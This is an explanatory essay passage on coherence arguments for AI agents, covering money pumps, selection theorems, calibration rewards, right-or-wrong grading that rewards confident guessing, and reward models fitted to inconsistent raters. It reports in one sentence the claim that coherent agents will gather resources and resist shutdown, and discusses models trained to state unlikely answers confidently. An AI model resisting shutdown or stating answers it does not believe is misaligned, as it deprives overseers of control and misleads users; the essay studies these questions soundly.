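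Greater coherence does not seem to improve accuracy much. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts to satisfy one check, the forecasts usually did better on that check, but not reliably on others. Asking all the questions in one session made GPT-OSS-120B almost perfectly coherent without further training, so a model can become much more coherent without learning anything new about the world.

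These results support a weaker claim than the correlation of 0.91 might suggest. Greater accuracy tends to bring greater coherence, because large inconsistencies worsen the score and because both depend on similar abilities. But a model can get nearly the best possible score on a set of questions while its answers still conflict, because the remaining conflicts are too small to lower an accuracy-based score much.

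### Training on coherence itself

Asking related questions together makes the answers more coherent, so Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to work through related events before answering a single question. A developer could reward useful intermediate reasoning steps, or reward a group of answers as a whole, perhaps using the guaranteed profit as the penalty. This penalty is exact, and developers can calculate it without knowing what eventually happened, so they could use it for events decades away.

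In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) makes the general case for such penalties and reviews earlier attempts to train models towards coherence. In one, Qiu and colleagues trained language models to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Andrews also recommends asking the same question in several wordings and penalising any differences between the answers. Developers could generate the questions automatically and use a second model to search for those most likely to produce conflicting answers.

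Coherence over time would need a further test. If a forecaster thinks tomorrow's news is equally likely to raise its estimate of an event's probability to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, its estimate today should be 0.6. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses conditions of this kind, called martingale conditions, to examine whether a model's successive predictions are consistent with each other, regardless of whether they are accurate.

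A model could satisfy a badly designed penalty without improving. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks. The linear program would catch this forecaster on the stock questions, because four ranges at 50% each add up to 200%, and a trader who bet against all four would be guaranteed a profit of 0.25 per unit staked. But no test of coherence can catch a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. Andrews therefore proposes using the penalties alongside training signals that depend on the facts, not in place of them.

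## The argument that task success selects for consistent preferences

Training can penalise incoherent beliefs by scoring related forecasts together, but task rewards are rarely based on comparing one choice with another. The usual reason to expect consistent preferences is therefore indirect: inconsistent agents waste resources, which makes them less successful.

*There Are No Coherence Theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) traces this argument to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, has defended it in several essays. As a claim about selection, the argument has three steps. First, if no utility function can represent an agent's preferences, the agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Second, dominated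 strategies waste money, time or other resources. Third, training and competition remove waste, so they should leave agents whose preferences a utility function can represent. Many writers add that such agents will pursue goals, gather resources and resist shutdown.

In Yudkowsky's example of a money pump, an agent pays a penny for each swap as it trades apples, bananas and cherries in a cycle. He argues that almost any reinforcement learning environment that bases rewards on later outcomes will penalize such circular strategies. On this view, natural selection also penalized them, which is why animals mostly behave as if they ranked their desires.

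Suppose a delivery robot earns a point for each parcel it delivers in an hour, and each delivery takes six minutes. In some attempts it drives once around three depots because it prefers each depot to the one before. At four minutes a leg, it wastes 12 minutes and delivers eight parcels instead of ten. Training strengthens what the robot did in the ten-parcel attempts, so the circling becomes rarer, even though nobody set out to exploit the robot.

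### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be a possible next action. Let U(h, a) be 1 if the agent does a after h, and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises U perfectly, even if all it does is twitch. Knowing that an AI system maximises some utility function therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do.

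*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Katja Grace, 2021) illustrates the objection with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This is not a money pump, because the traveller may have wanted to visit Paris. The traveller has paid to return to the starting point if outcomes are states of the world at one moment, but if outcomes are whole histories, no series of choices can reveal a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* limits outcomes to differences an agent can rationally care about. That might exclude the twitching, but the exclusion would rest on a judgement about which goals are reasonable rather than on a theorem.

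Shah treats a utility function as a compact description of choices. For 100 outcomes, a single ranking replaces a list of 4,950 pairwise choices, but that ranking could put any outcome first. In a world without chance, an AI that could predict everything would not need most of the axioms, only a consistent ranking of outcomes. This alone does not imply that the AI would be dangerous.

Under one proposed answer, a system is goal-directed only if treating it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. The twitching creature would not qualify, because a one-line program that prints "twitch" predicts it as well as a program that models the whole world. Shah replied that many people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but this does not make laptops dangerous.

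Yudkowsky answers that training would eliminate a preference for histories that contain pointless circles. This is plausible when the reward depends on later outcomes, but it assumes something about how developers train AI that no coherence theorem proves. Shah accepts that there are good reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but denies that coherence is one of them.

A critic of Yudkowsky's argument imagined a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about money and only want prices to show amusing numbers such as 666. Anyone could profit from their trades. A defender answered that the teenagers would soon run out of money and leave the market to consistent traders. This holds if losses reduce a trader's influence, but if someone refilled every account each morning, the teenagers could keep trading this way indefinitely.

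### Grace's reply and Ngo's response

Grace replied that coherence can make some behaviours more likely without making any impossible. Actions that look coherent from outside may also come from conflicting preferences. In one example, an assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to evening use only. The owner now pays $6 for less than the $5 membership offered. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices, perhaps one that values saying yes. But if the assistant actually wants the owner to have both money and a good membership, it has a reason to change.

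Grace describes three ways this pressure could act. The agent might reform itself, a designer or selection process might make it more coherent, or coherent rivals might outcompete it. Reform would probably leave most of the agent's aims intact. An agent that sometimes buys red balls for 15 blue ones and sometimes sells them for 10 loses five blue balls each time it does both. It is more likely to settle on a price of about 12 than to start valuing that exact sequence of trades. It would also pursue its aims more effectively, because it would no longer undo its own work.

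This claim concerns only the direction of the pressure, not its strength. Grace points out that people have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that the pressure may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. A system that consistently pays more for red balls on Tuesdays also has no internal conflict to resolve, although its owner may object to the higher price.

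Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted that anyone knows what it means for a real system to maximise expected utility, though he did not claim that Grace was wrong. Grace's reply depends on preferences existing separately from behaviour, but a footnote tentatively identifies them by a tendency to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. That tendency is a fact about behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies.

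Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when the points reach zero. People also die of too much injury, but their bodies contain no such number. A defender replied that proving doctors should use health points to set priorities would be a major advance. Ngo agreed that the number might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but thought it would mislead anyone who used it to design an artificial liver.

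Ngo's objection is most damaging to the idea that agents reform themselves, because an agent can resolve a conflict between its preferences only if it has preferences. Selection does not require them, because the score determines what counts as waste. A grader that counts parcels penalises the robot's circling whether or not the robot prefers anything.

In a later exchange, Grace and Shah found that they mostly agreed. Both accept that a system with weak or conflicting goals may become more consistent. Shah doubts that intelligence implies having goals in the first place. A very capable expert system, for example, might answer questions without caring about anything.

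### Wentworth's selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems*, John Wentworth points out that coherence theorems show only that a better strategy exists, and are not about selection. His programme is to find theorems about the kinds of goals, world models and internal structure that selection produces in broad classes of environments.

One example is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. Suppose gamblers can stake any share of their money, at even odds, on a coin that lands in their favour 60% of the time. Those who maximise expected money stake everything on every toss, and have a 0.6% chance of avoiding ruin for ten tosses. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their money stake 20% of their money each time, and 60 wins in 100 tosses would multiply it by about 7.5. If everyone bets on the same tosses, the second group will eventually hold nearly all the money. Both groups are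 coherent, so selection here favours one utility function over another.

Many coherence theorems implicitly assume that an agent has no internal state, so its choices depend only on the options it faces. An agent with internal state might keep whichever pizza it has, refusing to swap anchovy for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. Wentworth originally argued that such an agent can behave like a committee of agents with different utilities, each with a veto, without being exploitable.

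*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives the example of a two-person committee. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They will swap mushroom for pepperoni, but one of them vetoes any swap between anchovy and either of the others. If a refusal to swap meant equal utility, anchovy would have to equal both mushroom and pepperoni, although both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So no single utility function can represent the committee.

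### Thornley's case against coherence theorems

The committee violates completeness, the requirement to rank any two prospects. Thornley argues that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents must satisfy all the axioms of expected utility theory to avoid dominated strategies.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy its four axioms | A link between violations and losses |
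| Savage | A similar result that derives probabilities from preferences | A link between violations and losses |
| Dutch book | Incoherent credences allow a guaranteed loss | Limits on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Limits on preferences, and a link to losses |
| Complete class | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive |

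Having incomplete preferences is different from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever one gains an extra dollar. But if someone cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave them unable to choose. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

Such a person could lose money by swapping the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, because neither trade goes against their preferences. But they can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would keep the album, which they don't consider worse than the egg minus a dollar.

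Thornley proves that this policy never requires agents to act against their preferences if they foresee every offer, reason backwards from the last one and have transitive strict preferences. Suppose an agent turned down A and now must choose between C and B, which is worse than A. The policy requires it to take C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B, but then C would also be worse than A. An agent with foresight would not have given up A for a choice between two worse options.

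The money pumps for the other axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they fail if completeness fails. The book's pump for completeness itself assumes that earlier options do not affect which choice is rational now, but an AI that followed Thornley's policy would take those options into account.

### Replies to Thornley

In a discussion of *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Shah offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent would pay $2 to move from situation X to Y and $3 to move from Y to Z. If nobody can take its money by leading it around a cycle of moves, it must demand at least $5 to return from Z to X. Shah acknowledged that the theorem assumes the agent has a fixed price for every move, and that an exploiter might be needed to offer the moves. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it rules out only cycles, which is not enough to guarantee a utility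 function. They eventually agreed about the mathematics, but not about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated.

Yudkowsky replied that agents also follow a dominated strategy when they pass up free money. A commenter answered that an agent unable to rank an apple against a banana could still trade its apple for a banana and $10,000. Another critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences. One suggestion was a system that would need too much computation to rank all its options.

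Others argued that the policy would make an agent look as if its preferences were complete, because once it has given up the egg for the album, it must treat the album as better than the egg minus a dollar. Thornley agreed that enough varied choices would have this effect, but thought the effect might take a very long time to appear or might never appear.

The assumption that agents foresee their future offers is easier to challenge. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C but be unable to rank A against C. It might then choose C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A. If it had foreseen these offers, it would have taken A at the start. Thornley became less sure that advanced AI would know its future offers, and accepted that this money pump seems to work on an agent that doesn't.

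Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them. Suppose John and David choose pizza as a committee, and each can veto any swap. On 30 evenings a year they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on 60 others they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. They sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first swap, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his on the second. On average, they then have 30 fewer mushroom pizzas a year, 30 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas. Both are better off, and the committee has moved towards a complete ranking.

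They acknowledge that the argument is intuitive and not fully rigorous. It assumes that the two people expect the same offers. It also assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, although evolution or gradient descent could supply the foresight by completing the preferences in advance. A commenter added that negotiating contracts may require too many resources.

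Thornley objected that they considered only agents that veto any trade to an option they do not prefer. Such an agent would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it could later swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. An agent with foresight could accept both trades without completing its preferences. The contract therefore shows that completing preferences can help some agents, not that every agent must do so.

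### Coherent minds and coherent processes

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn questioned whether making AI more capable would make it more coherent, meaning free of conflicting drives and committed to the same purposes over time. People become more capable by earning money, making powerful friends and studying the world. They seek coherence by taking long walks to reflect, using psychedelic drugs or trying new ways of living. These activities compete for time, and people who pursue complete coherence may achieve little else. People and language models also acquire a tangle of habits long before they can examine them.

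Critics replied that this standard was too demanding. One argued that coherence allows an agent to want many different things and requires only that it not act against all of them at once. Another imagined a robot steered by two ferrets, one that wants bagels and one that wants to argue online. If the first sells the robot's phone for a few bagels and the second drops a box of 100 bagels to type a reply, both would get more of what they want by cooperating.

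The critic 1a3orn also pointed out that people can be highly coherent while playing chess or multiplying ten-digit numbers, and asked why the part of the mind that handles such a task should come to control everything else.

The most useful reply was that a long project needs many actions that serve the same end, so whatever completes it must behave consistently. That could be a process made up of a model, its instructions, notes and software tests, and perhaps other models. 1a3orn found this more plausible, but noted that a process can become coherent without the model's weights becoming coherent. For example, if tests reject every change that conflicts with a program's design, the program can be consistent even though the model that wrote it keeps proposing conflicting changes.

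GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, which were far more coherent within one session than across separate ones, already show a similar difference.

The critic who made the point about tasks also argued that the parts of a mind that have long-term goals would eventually control the other parts or bargain with them. 1a3orn replied that the environment might reward short-term habits instead, or that the other parts might combine against those with long-term goals. The outcome therefore depends on what training rewards as well as on capability.

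### What each step requires

Some inconsistencies do harm only if someone exploits them. The delivery robot wastes time even when no one exploits it, but an agent that would pay to trade fruit in a circle loses nothing until someone offers the trades. A commenter on Thornley's post described money pumps as "tiny selection theorems" for agents in hostile environments. They may matter to an AI that negotiates with strangers, but much less to one that proves theorems alone. An agent with incomplete preferences can lose out without an exploiter by passing up gains, but only if it has opportunities to make them.

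Training can remove an inconsistency only if the loss it causes affects the training score. Suppose the robot drives in circles only when a certain road is closed, on one shift in 10,000. Losing two parcels on that shift lowers its average by 0.0002 parcels per shift, which variation between attempts could easily hide. Theorems on regret, discussed later, make this dependence on the training tasks more precise. Competition after release can select against inconsistencies that training left in place, but only if the resulting losses influence which systems people keep using. Self-reform can prevent a loss that has never happened, but only if the agent foresees it and can change itself.

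The idea of waste also requires stable goals. The academic who paid to swap contracts wasted $60 because their preferences stayed the same throughout. Someone who sincerely changed their mind before each swap would have bought what they wanted each time.

A training score can act as a fixed goal within one task, but developers may reward different things in different tasks. Suppose one grader values a minute saved at $5 and another at $1. The best-scoring agent will pay $3 to save a minute in the first task and refuse to pay $2 to save one in the second. If it refused the first offer and accepted the second, it would save the same amount of time for $1 less. But its score would fall by $2 in the first task and $1 in the second, so training would preserve the inconsistency.

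## What reinforcement learning on task reward selects for

Rewarding different things in different tasks can preserve an inconsistency, but reward within a single task provably removes one that pretraining leaves. This inconsistency can arise when a model that has learned to predict people acts by doing what a successful person would probably do next. The model then chooses its first step as if someone else would take the later ones, though it will take them itself.

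### Choosing as if someone else will finish the job

Suppose a model has learned from the records of hikers trying to reach a hut before dark. Half take Route S, which succeeds half the time. The other half take Route R, which always succeeds if the hiker checks the map at a fork and always fails otherwise. Only 10% of the hikers on Route R check. Of every 100 hikers, 25 succeed by Route S and 5 by Route R, so a model that imitates successful hikers picks Route S five times as often as Route R.

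Every hiker who succeeded on Route R checked the map, so the model would check it too if it took R, and would always reach the hut. But the model takes Route S five times out of six, because R usually failed for the hikers, so it reaches the hut only 58% of the time.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) calls this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. The model's probabilities may obey every axiom of probability and describe the hikers perfectly, but its choice assumes behaviour that differs from what it will actually do. More records of the same hikers would therefore not correct the mismatch.

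Training the model on its own attempts does correct it. If the model repeatedly attempts the task and imitates its own successes instead of the hikers', its choices change as follows.

| | Odds of R to S | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hikers | 1:1 | 30% |
| Model imitating successful hikers | 1:5 | 58% |
| After one round of retraining | 2:5 | 64% |
| After two rounds | 4:5 | 72% |
| After three rounds | 8:5 | 81% |

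Each round of retraining doubles the odds of R over S, because R now succeeds twice as often. Natural selection would likewise double the odds of one type over another if it left twice as many offspring.

Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, proved that this kind of retraining never lowers the expected reward and that the model's behaviour converges. If the original model gave every action some probability in every situation, it converges to the best possible behaviour, and the mismatch disappears in the limit. The proof assumes a task with a fixed number of steps, a model that can see everything relevant about its situation, and exact learning.

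The condition on the original model is essential. If no hiker had ever checked the map, Route R would have produced no successes to imitate, so the model would always take S and succeed half the time. Its choice would fit its own later behaviour, so it would be consistent in this sense even though it performed poorly.

In the version Karwowski and Douglas analyse, the model learns from all its attempts, including failures, before it again infers which actions go with success. A model that learned only from successes could overestimate the chance of good luck. The two procedures give the same odds in the hiking example, but they can differ when chance affects what happens between steps.

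Karwowski and Douglas also tested retraining on 140 small, randomly generated decision problems, the largest of which had 122 possible situations. Over four rounds, reward rose as the mismatch fell, with an average correlation of 0.978 within each problem. Douglas and colleagues had found the same improvement in small neural networks playing simple games. Neither study tested a large language model, whose training only approximates the procedure in the proof.

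Retraining also corrects a related mistake, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the past. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that learns from the records of a stock trader with private information. The trader buys before prices rise and sells before they fall, so every recorded trade makes a profit. The model lacks this information and buys or sells at random, but it still predicts a profit because it treats its own trade as evidence of what the trader knew. Training on the results of its own trades would teach it that half of them lose money, though it would not supply the missing information. A language model can make a similar mistake. If it guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a paper, it may treat that guess as evidence and repeat the name with more confidence.

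### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Reward for success can also train a model to state answers that are unlikely to be right. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday but has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point by guessing 10 September.

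Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. They argue that this helps explain why models still confidently state falsehoods after training. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

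A model that guesses in this way can still be coherent. If it gives 10 September a probability of 1/365 and its utility is the number of points it scores, guessing maximises its expected utility. But it will state a date without hedging whether it is almost certain or has no idea, so its answers no longer reveal its credences.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

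| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, usual instructions | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong, usual instructions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer, usual instructions | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right, when told to always guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

Under the usual instructions, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than the other model, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Its lead disappears when both models guess, so the lead came from guessing more often, not from knowing more.

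A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when

p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust its caution to it.

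The later version also tested a simple consistency check on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also reduced right answers from 71% to 61%. The other three models also lost accuracy. A developer who selected for accuracy would therefore reject the check, even though it removed most of Gemini's wrong answers.

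When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 point, the check raised all four models' scores. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, every model scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering.

Benchmarks influence a model only through its developers' decisions, but right-or-wrong grades are also used as training rewards, which change its weights directly. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025), almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning has used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, such a reward does not depend on the model's confidence.

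In practice, confidence tends to rise. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with this reward. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its reasoning became more accurate, but a measure that counts only overconfidence worsened from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Rewarding honest confidence

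Damani and colleagues added a Brier score to the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q that the answer is right. Let c be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

reward = c − (q − c)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. An answer with a 40% chance earns at most 0.16 on average.

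Not every proper scoring rule would work here. If the log score replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would earn about −0.07 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0, because the stated confidence would be accurate. The model would therefore do better to answer wrongly on purpose than to give any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1, the reward for a right answer.

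Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
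|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with a reward for correctness alone improved calibration on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right. It was still wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it reported full confidence in every answer. On the other datasets, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse. Adding the Brier score to the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it on the other datasets, but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one percentage point.

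The model trained with the Brier score also reasoned about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this explains little of the improvement. Asking the correctness-trained model to do the same reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Other experiments found a larger loss of accuracy, including those by Ma and colleagues, who report that adding the Brier score noticeably reduced accuracy on competition mathematics. They also proved that when a model is overconfident but more confident in its right answers than its wrong ones, a training step that improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration. This is consistent with the formula above, which identifies the best combination of answer and confidence but doesn't guarantee that a training step that improves accuracy will also improve calibration, or vice versa.

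To solve this, they rewarded the model's reasoning for correctness and its stated confidence for calibration. They judged that confidence partly against the model's success rate across attempts at the same problem, which is a steadier target than a single right-or-wrong result. Across five mathematics benchmarks, calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy matched that of training on correctness alone.

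Developers can also reward a model for abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave full credit both for correct answers and for admissions of uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of one set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Never answering would maximise this reward, because abstaining always earns full credit. The model still attempted nearly half the questions, so training had not fully maximised its reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

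### Calibrated answers that still conflict

A calibration reward compares each confidence with the facts, not with the model's other confidences. Suppose a model has to say which of two towns is larger in one training question, and which is smaller in another. It names the first town both times, with 70% confidence that it is larger and 60% confidence that it is smaller. These add up to 130%, but each answer is rewarded separately, so the sum doesn't affect either reward.

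The conflict may still disappear as a by-product if the model uses the same information to answer both questions. It can persist if the wording of each question leads the model to use different information, as with the calibrated but conflicting forecasts of rain and dry weather.

Damani and colleagues tested a simpler kind of consistency by having their model answer the same question several times. When only one answer can be right, its average confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, the totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than for the model trained on correctness alone. Training with the Brier score thus made the model more coherent as a by-product.

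Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, found that a Llama model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward stated different confidences for answers that had the same meaning but different wording. They instead inferred confidence from how often a model's repeated attempts at a question agreed in meaning, and trained models so that greater agreement would indicate that an answer was more likely to be correct.

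The method generates eight attempts at each question and rewards the correct ones. Every attempt also gets an extra reward. For a right attempt, this is the fraction of the other seven that agree with it, and for a wrong attempt, the fraction that disagree. Suppose five attempts say Paris, which is right, two say Lyon and one says Nice. Each Paris attempt agrees with four of the other seven, so its extra reward is 4/7, or 0.57. Each Lyon attempt disagrees with six and gets 0.86, and the Nice attempt disagrees with all seven and gets 1. The separate reward for correctness is necessary because the extra reward alone can favour varied mistakes over right answers.

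Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and averaged their calibration error over that dataset and three others.

| Calibration error | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 |
| Correctness only | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
| Correctness and agreement | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.130 |

The rows are not fully comparable because the third uses stated confidence and the others use agreement between attempts. All three models were also slightly less accurate on HotpotQA than after training on correctness alone. The difference was largest for Llama, which scored 27.0% instead of 30.8%.

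A reward for calibration directly favours one kind of inconsistency. When a model is wrong, it gets more reward for giving a different wrong answer each time, because users can tell from the varied answers that it is unsure. Training on correctness alone gives every wrong answer zero reward, so a model can learn to repeat one mistake and look confident. Variation between attempts can therefore result from training for calibration, which matters for later measurements of that variation over long tasks.

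### A single score for inconsistent raters

Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for human judgement. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices, usually through the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

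Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the scores are numbers, they rank the answers to a prompt transitively, even if the raters' choices are not transitive.

Those choices can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses a cycle with these proportions to show that no score can fit every comparison. To predict a two-thirds preference, the first answer in each pair must score higher than the second by ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences would then add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle must add up to zero.

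If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. Its average log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could predict two thirds for each pair. If raters never compare A with C, the reward model fits the other two pairs perfectly and scores A higher than C by 2 ln 2. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, but two thirds prefer C.

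The resulting ranking of two answers can also depend on whether a third is included. Dong and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the usual training method ranks answers as a Borda count does, by how often each one wins across all comparisons. Suppose three raters in five rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If the data include only A and B, A scores higher because 60% of raters prefer it. If C is included and raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, since everyone prefers B to C. B now scores higher than A, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

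The AI system trained on these scores receives a consistent objective in either case because each score is a single number, much as a language model's probabilities for texts add up to 1 because of its design. The objective can be consistent even if the raters disagreed or the ranking represents them poorly.

A more capable reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dong and colleagues proved that a reward model's avoidable loss has exactly two parts. The first comes from failing to distinguish answers that people judge differently, and it shrinks as the model represents answers in more detail. The second comes from comparisons that no set of scores can fit all at once, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This part can grow with detail, because answers the model had treated as identical may turn out to belong to such a cycle. In experiments on ratings of jokes, sushi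 and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A similar result holds for direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

Raters in this procedure only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore score a cautious answer above a blunt one for one prompt and below it for a nearly identical prompt, and its training data would contain no direct comparison of the two judgements.

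## Inconsistencies that training never tests

If training data never compares two of a reward model's judgements, training cannot penalise a conflict between them. The same holds for the other forms of training described so far. Selection removes an inconsistency in proportion to how often it appears during training and how much it worsens the training score when it does.

Suppose one weight in a network controls only whether a model makes an inconsistent choice in one type of situation. That situation makes up a share f of training, the choice costs c points, and the model makes it with probability w. The choice then lowers the average score by

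f · c · w.

Gradient training changes the weight in proportion to the slope of this loss, so the weight changes at a rate proportional to f · c. Inconsistencies that are rare or add little to the loss, such as the delivery robot's circling on one shift in 10,000, should therefore fade slowly. If the situation never arises in training, f is zero and nothing removes the inconsistency.

The calculation assumes that the weight affects nothing else. Real networks use the same weights in many situations, which is the basis of the main objection to the claim.

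### What low regret forces an agent to distinguish

A theorem by Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes the claim precise for predictions. It belongs to Wentworth's programme of selection theorems. The agent must bet on whether an event will follow a given series of actions, such as whether a pump will start after two resets. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability w therefore wins with probability

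(1 − w)(1/2 + m) + w(1/2 − m) = 1/2 + m − 2mw.

Regret here is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. Dividing the shortfall, 2mw, by the best rate, 1/2 + m, gives

regret = w · 4m/(1 + 2m).

The table shows how often an agent can bet wrongly if its regret is at most 0.05.

| Probability of the event | m | Regret if the agent always bets wrongly | Highest w allowed |
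|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.889 | 5.6% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.333 | 15% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 27.5% |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.039 | 100% |

In the last row, even an agent that always makes the wrong bet stays under the limit.

How often a test occurs has a similar effect. Suppose average regret over a family of tests is 0.05, and a share q of the tests have an m of at least 0.4. The average w on those tests can be at most 0.05/(0.889q). If they make up half the family, this limit is about 11%. If they make up only 5%, the limit exceeds 100%, so the agent could get all of them wrong.

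The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose a pump's gauge shows the same reading after two different histories, but the pump will start 90% of the time after one and 10% after the other. An agent whose memory does not separate the histories must bet the same way after both. If the two are equally common, it bets wrongly half the time and has a regret of 0.44. An agent can therefore achieve low regret on such bets only if it remembers which history occurred. But Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that are "never tested by the goals".

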